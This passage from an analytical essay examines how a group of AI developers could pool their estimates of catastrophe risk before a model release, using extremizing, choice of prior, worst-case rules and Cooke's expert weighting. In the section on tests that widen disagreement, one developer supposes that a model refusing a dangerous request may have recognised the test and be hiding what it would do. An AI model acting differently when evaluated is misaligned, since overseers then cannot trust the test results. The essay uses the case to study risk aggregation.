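| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The factor multiplies the distance from 50% on a scale based on the bell curve. That scale behaves like log odds for middling probabilities but not for very small ones, so nobody should apply these numbers directly to a risk of 0.86%.)

If forecasters all have the same evidence, extremizing their pooled estimate isn't justified. When they share most of it, the amount each of them knows hardly affects how far to extremize. Frontier developers share so much of their evidence that a group of four probably belongs in the lower rows of the table. Each developer's private evidence, such as unpublished attempts to strip a model's safeguards or records of misuse by its own customers, could justify a factor above 1.

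Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tried the model on 44 "superforecasters", the top 1% of participants in an earlier year of the same competition, who forecast 123 events. They estimated the overlap from the forecasts, without knowing any outcomes, by taking similar forecasts as a sign of shared evidence and forecasts far from 50% as a sign that the forecasters know a lot. The model had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.128 for the average of log odds and 0.132 for the average of probabilities. They also report that forecasts from a team of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, because the members are well informed and work together.

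That method of estimating overlap would fail for catastrophes. Four developers who all said 0.1% would look extremely well informed, because 0.1% is far from 50%. But they might have started from the view that catastrophes are rare and learned nothing since.

The model also assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated. If developers are too optimistic, extremizing away from 50% adds to the error. Suppose the true risk is 3% and the developers' average is 1%. Extremizing with *d* = 1.5 would lower their final figure to 0.1%, which is thirty times too low, while the average was only three times too low.

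### The starting point decides the direction

Now suppose the two-headed coin is in a basket with 999 fair ones. Someone draws a coin and tosses it twice, Ann and Ben again see one toss each, and both tosses land heads. Each should now give a 0.2% probability that the coin is two-headed, up from 0.1%. With both tosses, they should say 0.4%. If an evaluator extremized their two reports of 0.2% from 50% with *d* = 2, the result would be 0.0004%, which is a thousand times too low. Extremizing from 50% treats each report of 0.2% as evidence against the two-headed coin, even though each toss was evidence for it.

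Extremizing should therefore move the estimate away from where the forecasters started. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, define it generally, as an adjustment directly away from a reference value. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, show that the reference should be the average outcome. For a yes-or-no event, that is how often events of the kind happen, often called the base rate or the prior. On the log odds scale the rule becomes

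new log odds = start + *d* × (pooled log odds − start).

With a start of 50%, the log odds are zero, so this reduces to the original formula. The table applies it to Example A, with *d* = 1.5 and a pooled estimate of 0.86%.

| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 0.80% |
| 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 7.5% |

The developers' estimates are the same in every row. The release goes ahead if the starting point is above about 0.63% and stops if it is below. A group that begins by thinking catastrophe very unlikely ends up the most worried, because it takes more alarming evidence to bring its members to the same estimates. If everyone began at 0.01% and the four now average 0.86%, they must have found a lot of such evidence, and each of them has seen only some of it.

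The starting point mattered on Metaculus too. Across 899 resolved questions, the plain average of log odds had a log score of 0.370. Extremizing from 50% improved it to about 0.350. Extremizing from 36%, the proportion of those questions that had resolved "yes", improved it to 0.340. Nobody could have known that proportion exactly in advance, but it seems to have been fairly stable.

### A factor for small groups

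Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, offer a way to choose *d* without past data. They ask what a method can guarantee when the overlap in the experts' evidence is unknown and could be the worst possible. They measure how much the method reduces expected squared error relative to reporting the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone who knew everything the experts know could achieve.

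With four experts, picking one at random guarantees 25% of that reduction, and averaging guarantees 41%. No method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 44%. Averaging and then moving away from the prior guarantees 49%, if the factor for *k* experts is

*d* = *k* × (√(3*k*² − 3*k* + 1) − 2) / (*k*² − *k* − 1).

This gives a factor of 1.29 for two experts, 1.48 for four and 1.6 for eight, and it never exceeds 1.73, however many experts there are. The factor is a compromise, because the best value depends on how much evidence the experts share. In one of their examples, the best factor for four experts is 4 if the experts' evidence is independent and 1 if it is identical.

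The guarantee assumes diminishing returns, which roughly means that each expert's evidence adds less when more of the others' evidence is already known. That seems reasonable when developers run similar tests, but it can fail. For example, one developer might find that its model can design a dangerous pathogen, while another finds that the companies that make DNA to order would not detect such a design. Neither finding is very alarming without the other, so both developers might report a low risk, and no adjustment of their average would reveal the danger.

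Neyman and Roughgarden also proved their result for plain averages of quantities, such as forecasts of economic growth, and not for log odds. Applied directly to the probabilities in Example A, which average 2.9%, their method gives 4.3% from a prior of 0.1% and an impossible −0.5% from a prior of 10%. Using the factor on log odds, as in the Metaculus test, avoids impossible answers, but the proof doesn't cover that use. On log odds, a factor of 1.48 gives almost the same results for Example A as the 1.5 in the table.

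With four developers, the exact factor therefore matters less than the prior. At a prior of 50%, any factor from 1.2 to 1.7 leads to the same decision, and the same is true at a prior of 0.1%.

### What prior could anyone defend?

The model of overlapping evidence uses a prior of 50% because it seems the least informative choice. For an irreversible step, that prior would be a strong claim, since it implies that we should expect half of all such releases to end in catastrophe.

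History is a better guide, but it doesn't give one answer. If an event has not happened in *n* attempts and nothing else is known about how often it happens, a standard rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that it happens next time at 1/(*n* + 2). That is about 1% after 100 harmless releases and about 0.1% after 1,000. In Example A, the 1% figure leads to 0.80% and a release, and the 0.1% figure leads to 2.5% and a halt. The group would have to decide which past releases count. Including every small model ever published easily brings the total to 1,000, but most of those models couldn't have caused a catastrophe, so their safety is weak evidence about a much more capable one.

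A developer that wants to publish also has a reason to argue for a *high* prior, because with the four estimates fixed, a higher prior lowers the pooled estimate. Its rivals could argue for a low prior to stop the release. Few readers would notice which outcome such an argument favoured.

The group could avoid the argument by measuring the relevant starting point, which is the developers' view after they have taken in everything they share and before they look at their private tests. In each row of the next table, four developers start at 0.1%, read the same papers, and then each run one private test. The tests are independent and all give the same result.

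| Papers multiply the odds by | Each private test multiplies the odds by | Each developer reports | All the evidence together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.6% | 14% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 12 | ½ | 0.6% | 0.08% |

Four identical reports of 0.6% are compatible with a risk of 14% or of 0.08%. In the top row, the papers moved everyone to 0.2% and alarming tests then raised each estimate to 0.6%, so the full evidence puts the risk far above 0.6%. In the bottom row, the papers moved everyone to 1.2% and reassuring tests then lowered each estimate to 0.6%, so the full evidence puts the risk far below 0.6%. The original 0.1% is the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs the estimates developers held after the papers but before the tests.

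To find the starting point, an evaluator could ask each developer for an estimate based on a common file of papers and public test results, then average these estimates. Each developer would later give a second estimate that also reflects its private results. Alternatively, trained forecasters who had seen only the common file could supply the starting point, which would also reduce the influence of the developers' optimism.

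The group still has to choose *d*. Measured from the shared view, *d* is 4 if the private tests are independent and close to 1 if they all came from the same contractor's faulty environment. The developers' lists of contractors and test environments would help with this. The group should require better proof of independence to count four reassuring tests fully than to count four alarming ones fully, because developers under pressure to release are more likely to share a test that misses a danger than one that falsely reports it.

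### Asking developers to predict each other

Another family of methods estimates the effect of shared evidence by asking each person two questions: what is your estimate, and what do you think the others' estimates will average? *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) combines the answers with a short formula:

3 × (average estimate) − 2 × (average prediction of the others' estimates).

To see why this works, suppose many people estimate how often a coin lands heads. They have all watched the same set of tosses, in which 70% were heads, and each has also watched a private set of the same size. The true rate is 50%. The private sets average 50%, so the estimates average 60%. Each person then predicts the average of the others' estimates. They know the others also saw the common 70%, and their best guess for the others' private tosses is their own estimate of the coin, which averages 60%. The predictions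 therefore average 65%, halfway between 70% and 60%. The formula gives 3 × 60 − 2 × 65 = 50%, the true rate.

People's predictions of each other's estimates lean further towards the shared evidence than their own estimates do, so the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction shows which way the shared evidence shifts the estimates. The multipliers 3 and 2 are exactly right when shared and private evidence carry equal weight. The formula corrects too much if private evidence carries more weight, and too little if it carries less.

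The method suits an unprecedented event because it needs no prior and no record of past outcomes. An evaluator can also check the predictions immediately against the other developers' answers, and could reward accuracy without waiting for a catastrophe.

Four developers are probably too few for the formula to help, unless they know each other's views unusually well. When the four developers all consulted the same language model, the group's error variance rose from 0.25 to 0.31. If they predicted one another perfectly by the reasoning above, the evaluator could bring it back to 0.25 by applying the formula to log odds. But the formula doubles any error in the average prediction, and the benefit disappears once the random error in each developer's prediction exceeds half the spread between the developers' own estimates. In Example A, that is an error of about a factor of 2.7.

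Developers that publish their views as "low" or "very low" could hardly predict each other that well. If the four in Example A expected their rivals to average 0.5%, the formula would give 2.5%, but if they expected 1.5%, it would give 0.28%. Researchers have usually tested these methods on much larger groups. A related method, which compares the number of estimates above the group's average with the number of predictions above it, outperformed competing methods on coin-tossing tasks only in groups of more than 30 people.

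The formula is also easier to manipulate than an average. Under the average of log odds, a developer that reports a tenth of its real estimate lowers the pooled odds by a factor of 1.8. Under neutral pivoting, the same developer could also claim to expect estimates from its rivals ten times higher than it really does, and the two lies together would lower the pooled odds by a factor of 18. An evaluator could still ask for the predictions and leave them out of the calculation, because if a developer's rivals turn out to be far more worried than it expected, they may have seen evidence that it hasn't.

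## Should the group act on the most pessimistic estimate?

Averaging and extremizing both turn the four estimates into one probability. A more cautious approach is to keep all four and check whether the release would still be acceptable if the most worried developer were right. In Example A that developer puts the risk at 10%, ten times the stop line, so the group does not release.

An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities used in place of a single number. Under the worst-case rule, the group calculates the expected value of each action under every probability in the set, then picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest. To do this, the developers need to assign values to the outcomes. A 1% stop line implies that a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a safe release is good, because the expected harm and benefit are then equal at a 1% risk. If a safe release counts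 as 1, a catastrophe as −99 and holding back as 0, a release with a risk of *p* is worth 1 − 100*p*. The four developers in Example A would value it at 0.9, 0.5, 0 and −9. The lowest of these is worse than the 0 for holding back, so the rule favours holding back.

When holding back is worth 0 on everyone's view, the rule amounts to publishing only if every developer judges the release acceptable.

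### From one person's doubts to a group's

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986; journal version 1989) gave the rule its standard form. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn explains this, because anyone who thinks it is below 50% should be glad to bet on red there.

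Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person has too little information to settle on one probability, so they consider several and value each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If the share of black balls could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $40 at worst, compared with $50 for the known urn.

They then prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if following the worst-case rule with some set of probabilities. The most distinctive condition, which concerns hedging, is that a mixture of two equally attractive gambles must be at least as attractive as either. In the unknown urn, for example, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours.

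The set in this theorem belongs to one person and comes from that person's preferences, so the theorem gives a group no reason to use four companies' answers as its set. Stewart and Ojea Quintana offer a reason in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*. They follow the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that people starting a joint inquiry should keep only the beliefs they share and suspend judgment on the rest. The developers in Example A agree that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, but none of them believes the average, 2.9%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana therefore represent the group by all its members' opinions, together with every weighted average of them. Including the averages doesn't affect the worst-case rule, since the worst case always lies at one end of the range.

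A range also avoids some problems with averages. If the model passes a test that divides everyone's odds by three, the range in Example A becomes 0.03% to 3.6%, whether the developers combine their opinions before or after the test. If two developers both put the total risk at 2.1% but disagree about which of two dangers accounts for most of it, the range for the total is the single value 2.1%. But the group has to apply the rule to each developer's whole opinion, because taking the higher estimate for each danger separately would give 4%, nearly twice what either developer believes.

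Stewart and Ojea Quintana leave open how a group should act on its range of estimates, and list several decision rules it could use. Choosing the worst-case rule needs a further argument.

### Why be so cautious?

One argument is that the evidence doesn't support a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin nobody has tossed. Someone who had to give one probability would say 50% for both, despite having far more evidence about the first. The philosopher Adam Elga describes a harder case, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody can say with any confidence how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. For a developer, estimating the chance of catastrophe from a new kind of model seems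 more like predicting the next object from the bag than the next toss of the tested coin.

Defenders of single probabilities reply that the tested and untested coins differ in how much new evidence changes the estimate. One more toss hardly changes it for the tested coin but changes it a lot for the untested one. I find this reply fairly persuasive for irreversible steps, because a group whose estimate could easily change has a reason to wait for more evidence, even if it uses a single number.

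A wrongly delayed release does far less harm than a catastrophe, but the stop line already accounts for that difference, so it isn't a further reason to act on the highest estimate. If a group sets the line at 1% because a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as a safe release is good, and then also acts on the highest estimate, it counts the same reason twice.

Elkin (2021) proposes in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation* that a group should never buy or sell a bet at a price that any member regrets at the time. Suppose a couple is buying a used car that one of them thinks is worth $10,000 and the other $6,000. If they compromise on $8,000, the second regrets the purchase immediately. Publishing a model resembles selling a bet on catastrophe, because the developers gain something now and face the loss if it happens. A developer that puts the risk at 10% would regret selling that bet at a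 price that only makes sense below 1%. Keeping all the estimates instead of averaging them prevents this.

Elkin accepts that people may regret *not* betting, but says they do so only after learning the outcome. That doesn't seem right for Example A. The developer who estimates the risk at 0.1% thinks the release is worth 0.9, and would already regret passing it up on the day of the decision. The criterion favours inaction because it counts only the regrets of those who wanted to hold back.

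### How often the rule errs

If the group publishes only when all four developers judge the step safe, it lets the dangerous release in Example B through 0.06% of the time when the developers' errors are independent and about 3% of the time when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the group averages the log odds instead, those rates are 2.3% and 12%.

The extra safety comes with more false alarms. If the true risk is instead one standard deviation below the line, at least one of the four developers will wrongly object 50% of the time with independent errors, and 35% of the time at a correlation of 0.6. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic developer deciding instead of the most optimistic.

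The rule also gets stricter as the group grows. The highest of four independent estimates is on average about one standard deviation above the truth, and the highest of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above it. The table shows the effect on a safe step, with the second column using the spread from Example A.

| Developers | Highest estimate is typically too high by (independent errors) | Safe step blocked, independent errors | Safe step blocked, correlation 0.6 |
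|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a factor of 3 | 29% | 24% |
| 4 | a factor of 7.5 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | a factor of 20 | 82% | 49% |
| 20 | a factor of 39 | 97% | 58% |

With ten developers and a true risk of 0.1%, the highest estimate would typically be about 2%. A group that acted on it would block most releases that are ten times safer than its limit requires.

The decision theorist Robert Nau objected that a combined range of opinion can only grow as more people join and reflects the least informative among them, whereas a larger group ought to be able to reach a more precise view. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that more people naturally have less common ground, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by investigating, not by pooling opinions. This is a good reply if the aim is to find common ground, but developers want to know how dangerous a release is. For that purpose, a tenth honest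 estimate is extra information and should not make a safe release harder to approve.

Carelessness also becomes more of a problem as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of a blunder, such as misreading a test, that pushes its estimate above the line. With four developers, at least one blunders 19% of the time, and with ten, 40% of the time. In a study of earthquake hazard at American nuclear sites, one expert's view had a similar effect on the average. Under the worst-case rule, a carelessly low estimate can do harm only if every other developer also judges the release safe.

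A group could investigate an alarming estimate and drop it if it rests on a mistake. But the members would then need a way to decide which estimates to drop, and the developer that wants to publish will argue for dropping the highest.

### When a test makes things worse

Evidence can widen the range of estimates, even if everyone interprets it reasonably. Suppose two developers both put the risk of a release at 0.6% and plan to test whether the model refuses a dangerous request. Both think the model is equally likely to refuse or help. The first would take a refusal as a sign of safety and lower its estimate to 0.1%, but raise it to 1.1% if the model helped. The second suspects that a refusal would mean the model had recognised the test and was hiding what it would do, so it would raise its estimate to 1.1% after a refusal and lower it to 0.1% if the model helped.

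Before the test, the highest estimate is 0.6% and the group publishes. After the test, the highest estimate is 1.1%, whatever the result, and the group does not publish. A developer that wants to publish would therefore do better to skip the test. The average of the probabilities is 0.6% both before and after the test.

Philosophers call this widening dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it undermines the statistician I. J. Good's standard result that free information is worth having on average. The main defence it gives is that nobody in such a group has reasoned badly, because the members always disagreed about what the test would mean and the result brought that disagreement into the open. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana, 2017) adds that the widening may be temporary, citing the result that people who agree about what is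 impossible will almost surely converge given enough evidence. Developers deciding on one release may never have that much.

The developers can avoid the problem by agreeing before the test how much each result should change the odds, so that everyone's estimate moves in the same direction. In Example A, the most worried developer's estimate would drop below 1% after evidence that is more than 11 times as likely if the release is safe as it is if the release would lead to catastrophe. Two independent tests could provide that evidence if each result were about 3.4 times as likely if the release is safe. Looking at the highest estimate is useful mainly because it shows the developer that wants to publish how strong its evidence must be.

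If a developer reports a risk of 100%, no test result could lower its estimate, because updating on evidence leaves a probability of 100% unchanged. A group that acts on the most pessimistic estimate would need to cap estimates below 100%, or one such member could permanently block every release.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Holding back had a value of 0 in the calculation for Example A, as not betting does in Elkin's. But a world without the release also has risks, and developers disagree about them. Suppose two developers answer both questions an evaluator might ask.

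| | Risk of catastrophe if the group publishes | Risk if nobody publishes a comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10% | 10.1% |
| Second developer | 4% | 1% |

If the group compares the worst case for each action, publishing has a 10% risk and holding back has a 10.1% risk, so it publishes, even though the second developer thinks the release adds three percentage points of risk and the first thinks it removes only a tenth of a point. Both worst-case figures come from the first developer, which is more pessimistic about the world in general. If the group applies the rule to the *added* risk instead, the worst case is three points and the group holds back. It also holds back if it averages the probabilities, which gives an added risk of 1.45 points.

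The result of requiring everyone to agree also depends on the default. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choosing an action because it is better under every probability in the set from choosing it because its worst case is better. The first standard often gives no answer. In Example A, two developers favour the release, one is indifferent and one opposes it, so the default applies, and the group stops if the default is to hold back. If the group instead needs everyone's agreement to *block* a release, a dangerous step in Example B goes ahead 50% of the time, as it would without the group.

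Unanimity can also mislead. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that people who share a set of probabilities but want different things can agree by relying on different probabilities in that set. Suppose two companies accept that a released model has between a 20% and 80% chance of becoming popular. One would profit if it became popular and the other if it flopped. Both might support the release, although no single probability makes it worthwhile for both. This is a reason to ask developers for estimates instead of votes.

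The worst-case rule can also give bad results when the group applies it to one decision at a time. Elga imagines a coin of unknown bias and two bets, offered one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone could have an expected loss of $10, so someone who applies the rule to each in turn refuses both, even though accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws and one that repairs them might each look too risky to release alone but acceptable as a pair, so the group should jointly assess releases that offset each other.

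### Rivals who exaggerate

Under the worst-case rule, a company can delay a competitor by reporting a risk of only 1%. If four developers average their probabilities, it may have to report as much as 4%. A false report of 1% is also hard to expose, because 1% is an ordinary estimate for a powerful model.

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn because in real life anyone who offers you a bet may have rigged it. If that's right, people are wary of the person offering the bet and may not mind the uncertainty itself. A group of developers likewise has good reason to be wary of the company that wants to publish, but almost as much reason to be wary of the competitors who would gain from stopping it.

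If every developer can veto the others, they might all avoid using the veto for fear of being vetoed in turn, which would suppress honest objections as well as dishonest ones. Or they might use it freely, and then a company that has had several safe releases blocked would probably leave the group and publish anyway.

### Milder versions

A group could act on the second-highest estimate, so that no single careless or dishonest company could stop a release. In Example A the second-highest estimate is exactly 1%, which is just enough to stop the release. If that developer had said 0.9%, the release would have gone ahead, even though another developer estimated 10%.

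Another option is to discard the highest and lowest estimates and apply the worst-case rule to the rest. With four developers, this means using the second-highest estimate. In larger groups, discarding a fixed share keeps the rule from getting stricter as members join. If a group discards the top fifth, the highest remaining estimate is about 0.84 standard deviations above the truth, however many members the group has.

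A third version goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. It values each action by mixing its worst and best cases:

*α* × (worst expected outcome) + (1 − *α*) × (best expected outcome).

*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes *α* as a pessimism–optimism index. At *α* = 1 the formula gives the worst-case rule, and at *α* = 0 the group looks only at the best case. *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2004) sets out conditions under which someone with a set of probabilities would choose this way. In Example A, the release is worth 0.9 − 9.9*α*, so the group publishes only if *α* is below about 9%. The formula leaves out the two middle estimates and gives no way to choose *α*.

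Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, avoid choosing *α* by preferring one action to another only if both its best and its worst case are better. Suppose the developers could also offer the model as a hosted service, with half the benefit of publishing and one-fiftieth of the risk. Across the estimates of Example A, hosting is worth between 0.30 and 0.50, so it beats holding back in both cases. Publishing ranges from −9 to 0.9. Its best case is better than hosting's but its worst case is much worse, so the method doesn't rank the two. The group would prefer publishing only if it used the mixed formula with *α* below about 4%.

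### One alarm among four

Suppose four developers each run a different test on similar models. Three find nothing and put the risk of a release at 0.1%. The fourth finds that its model can help a novice get past a safeguard against biological weapons, and puts the risk at 10%. All four keep their estimates after discussing the result.

Under the worst-case rule, the group holds back. The second-highest estimate and the median are both 0.1%, so using either would allow the release. Averaging the log odds gives 0.32%, which would also allow it, but averaging the probabilities gives 2.6%, which would not.

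Which of these is right depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. If the group gives it a probability of *q*, the risk is 10% × *q* + 0.1% × (1 − *q*). This exceeds 1% when *q* is above about 9%, so the group should publish only if it is at least 91% sure that the fourth developer is mistaken. The threshold for *α* in Example A is the same because, with only two views, the weight on the worst case acts as the probability that the pessimist is right. A group would do better to argue about that probability directly.

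The group can also investigate the alarm before deciding. Suppose it gives the alarm an even chance of being genuine, and an investigation that would settle the matter would delay publication enough to lose a tenth of the benefit. Publishing immediately has a risk of 5.05% and is worth about −4. Holding back permanently is worth 0. Investigating first, and publishing only if the alarm proves false, is worth 0.4. Expected-value reasoning therefore justifies stopping to investigate one developer's warning, but not holding back permanently because of that warning alone.

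### Would a lower stop line do the same job?

If the worst-case rule appeals mainly because it is strict, the group could instead average the estimates and use a lower line. The table compares the options for Example B, with four developers and no shared bias. Its columns cover steps whose risk is one standard deviation above the original 1% line (dangerous) or below it (safe). The lower line assumes the spread of Example A.

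| The group publishes if | Dangerous step goes ahead, independent errors | Dangerous step goes ahead, correlation 0.6 | Safe step blocked, independent errors | Safe step blocked, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest estimate is below 1% | 0.06% | 3.1% | 50% | 35% |
| The second-highest is below 1% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 12% | 17% |
| The average of log odds is below 1% | 2.3% | 12% | 2.3% | 12% |
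| The average of log odds is below 0.3% | 0.06% | 2.7% | 22% | 32% |

Averaging log odds with a threshold of 0.3% blocks fewer safe steps than the worst-case rule without letting through more dangerous ones, because it uses all four estimates instead of only the highest. The advantage is large when errors are independent but small when their correlation is 0.6. It can also disappear if the developers share a bias. If they all underestimate the risk by 1.5 standard deviations and their errors are otherwise independent, the worst-case rule lets the dangerous step through 23% of the time, compared with 41% for the average. At a correlation of 0.6, the figures are 43% and 44%.

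The average of four probabilities is at least a quarter of the highest. A rule that stops a release when the average estimate reaches 0.25% therefore stops every release that the worst-case rule stops at 1%. It also stops some that the worst-case rule allows, such as one whose risk all four developers estimate at 0.3%.

Whether that release should go ahead depends on the stakes. If the group values the benefits of the release as highly as saving 100 lives, and the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, the stop line should be about 1%, and a unanimous estimate of 0.3% is acceptable. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000, the line should be about 0.1%, and the group should refuse the release, even though the worst-case rule with a 1% line would have allowed it. A group that acts on the highest estimate therefore still needs to work out how bad the catastrophe would be.

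Lowering the line doesn't stop rivals from exaggerating if the group averages probabilities. Suppose three developers put the risk at 0.05%. A fourth that reports 1% brings the average to 0.29%, enough to stop the release under a line of 0.25%. If the group averaged log odds with a line of 0.3%, the fourth developer would have to report about 40%, which the others would surely ask it to justify. With log odds, the group would still need a floor on estimates to guard against a developer that understates the risk.

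## Can developers be weighted by how well they have forecast before?

Every rule so far treats the four developers equally. If one of them has forecast much better than the others, the group could give its estimate more weight, or use only that estimate. Catastrophes are too rare to provide a forecasting record, so the usual substitute is seed questions with checkable answers.

### Cooke's classical model

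The best-known method for turning seed questions into weights is the "classical model" of the mathematician Roger Cooke, which he sets out in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*. Each expert answers about ten seed questions from their own field. For each question, they give three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth should fall in those bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

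The calibration score tests whether it did. Let *N* be the number of questions, *s*₁ to *s*₄ the shares of true answers that fell in each band, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ the expected shares. The model calculates

*R* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. *R* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get an *R* at least this large through bad luck. Suppose a careful developer and a confident one each answer ten questions.

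| | Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | *R* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Careful developer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Confident developer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |

The confident developer's ranges missed the truth four times in ten, when a well-calibrated developer would expect one miss. The score of 0.10 is still not very low, because ten questions are weak evidence. (The formula is also lenient with so few questions. The exact probability is about 6%.)

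The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of that interval that an expert's four bands cover, the score for the question is

*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄).

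Suppose the question is what a new model will score out of 100 on some test. The careful developer answers 20, 40 and 60, the confident one answers 50, 60 and 70, and the true score is 58. The extended interval runs from 15 to 75, and the information scores are 0.16 for the careful developer and 0.75 for the confident one.

An expert's weight is proportional to its calibration score times its information score. If the other nine questions give similar information scores, the careful developer gets 64% of the weight and the confident one 36%. If the confident developer had missed six times, three on each side, its calibration score would have been 0.002 and its weight about 1%. Calibration therefore affects the weights much more than information, which mostly separates experts with similar calibration.

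Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke's proof that honest answers earn the best score in the long run requires this cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the weighted pool its best score on the seed questions. In the example, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.83 would give the careful developer all the weight. The group then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities for the question it cares about.

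### Testing the weights on new questions

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance-based weights with equal weights in 45 completed studies. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the performance-weighted pool scored higher in 44 of them. But Cooke and Goossens scored both pools with the same questions and formula used to set the performance weights, which gave that pool an advantage.

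Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and scored the pool on the missing question. The weighted pool won in 9 of 14 studies, a result that good would happen by luck 21% of the time. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe two later tests of this kind by other researchers. The first found a significant advantage across 28 studies, and the second found none across 40.

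Cooke replied that testing the weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads five times in ten. Both have done equally well, so the weighted pool gives heads 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives tails only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the pool predicts every omitted toss badly. Cooke is right about the bias, but his example also shows that one answer can greatly change weights based on ten questions.

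Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the weighted pool on the other 20%, averaging over every possible split. It did better than the equally weighted pool in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), and the weighted pool did better in 42. Its combined score, calibration multiplied by information, was typically 1.63 times that of the equally weighted pool.

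That gain came entirely from narrower ranges. The weighted pool was less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A narrower range is useful to an engineer choosing the height of a dyke, but developers deciding on an irreversible step are already in danger of being too sure.

The weights improved single best guesses only slightly. The weighted pool's guess was within 10% of the truth on 94 of 569 questions, compared with 81 for the equally weighted pool. Across all the questions, the typical error was about 13% larger with equal weights. Asking experts for ranges helped more than weighting them. In one study, 48 experts guessed how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533. When the researchers instead averaged the experts' whole distributions, the median of the result was close to the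 true figure of 200, with or without weights.

Two studies show how much the results vary. In one, 12 experts estimated how people respond to doses of bioterror agents. The weighted pool scored four times as high as equal weights on the questions that set the weights, and twice as high on held-out questions. In a study of surgical procedures, the weighted pool scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights on the original questions but less than half as high on held-out ones. Four of Colson and Cooke's studies had only four experts, like the group in Example A, and in all four the weighted pool scored higher than equal weights, by factors of 1.3 to 1.7. If weighting made no difference, that would happen one time in sixteen.

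### Are some experts really better?

Equal weighting would make sense if experts differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they do by shuffling each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

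Most experts were poorly calibrated. Only 140 of the 530 had a calibration score above 5%, and the best and worst scores in a panel usually differed by a factor of ten thousand or more. Most studies had one or two experts who did well, and weighting helped most when one excellent expert received all the weight.

Frontier developers may differ less than that. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to the answers of several language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and the weights helped most when some were unreliable. Four companies with able staff and similar evidence are closer to a group of strong models, although able staff at NASA were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

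### How many questions would four developers need?

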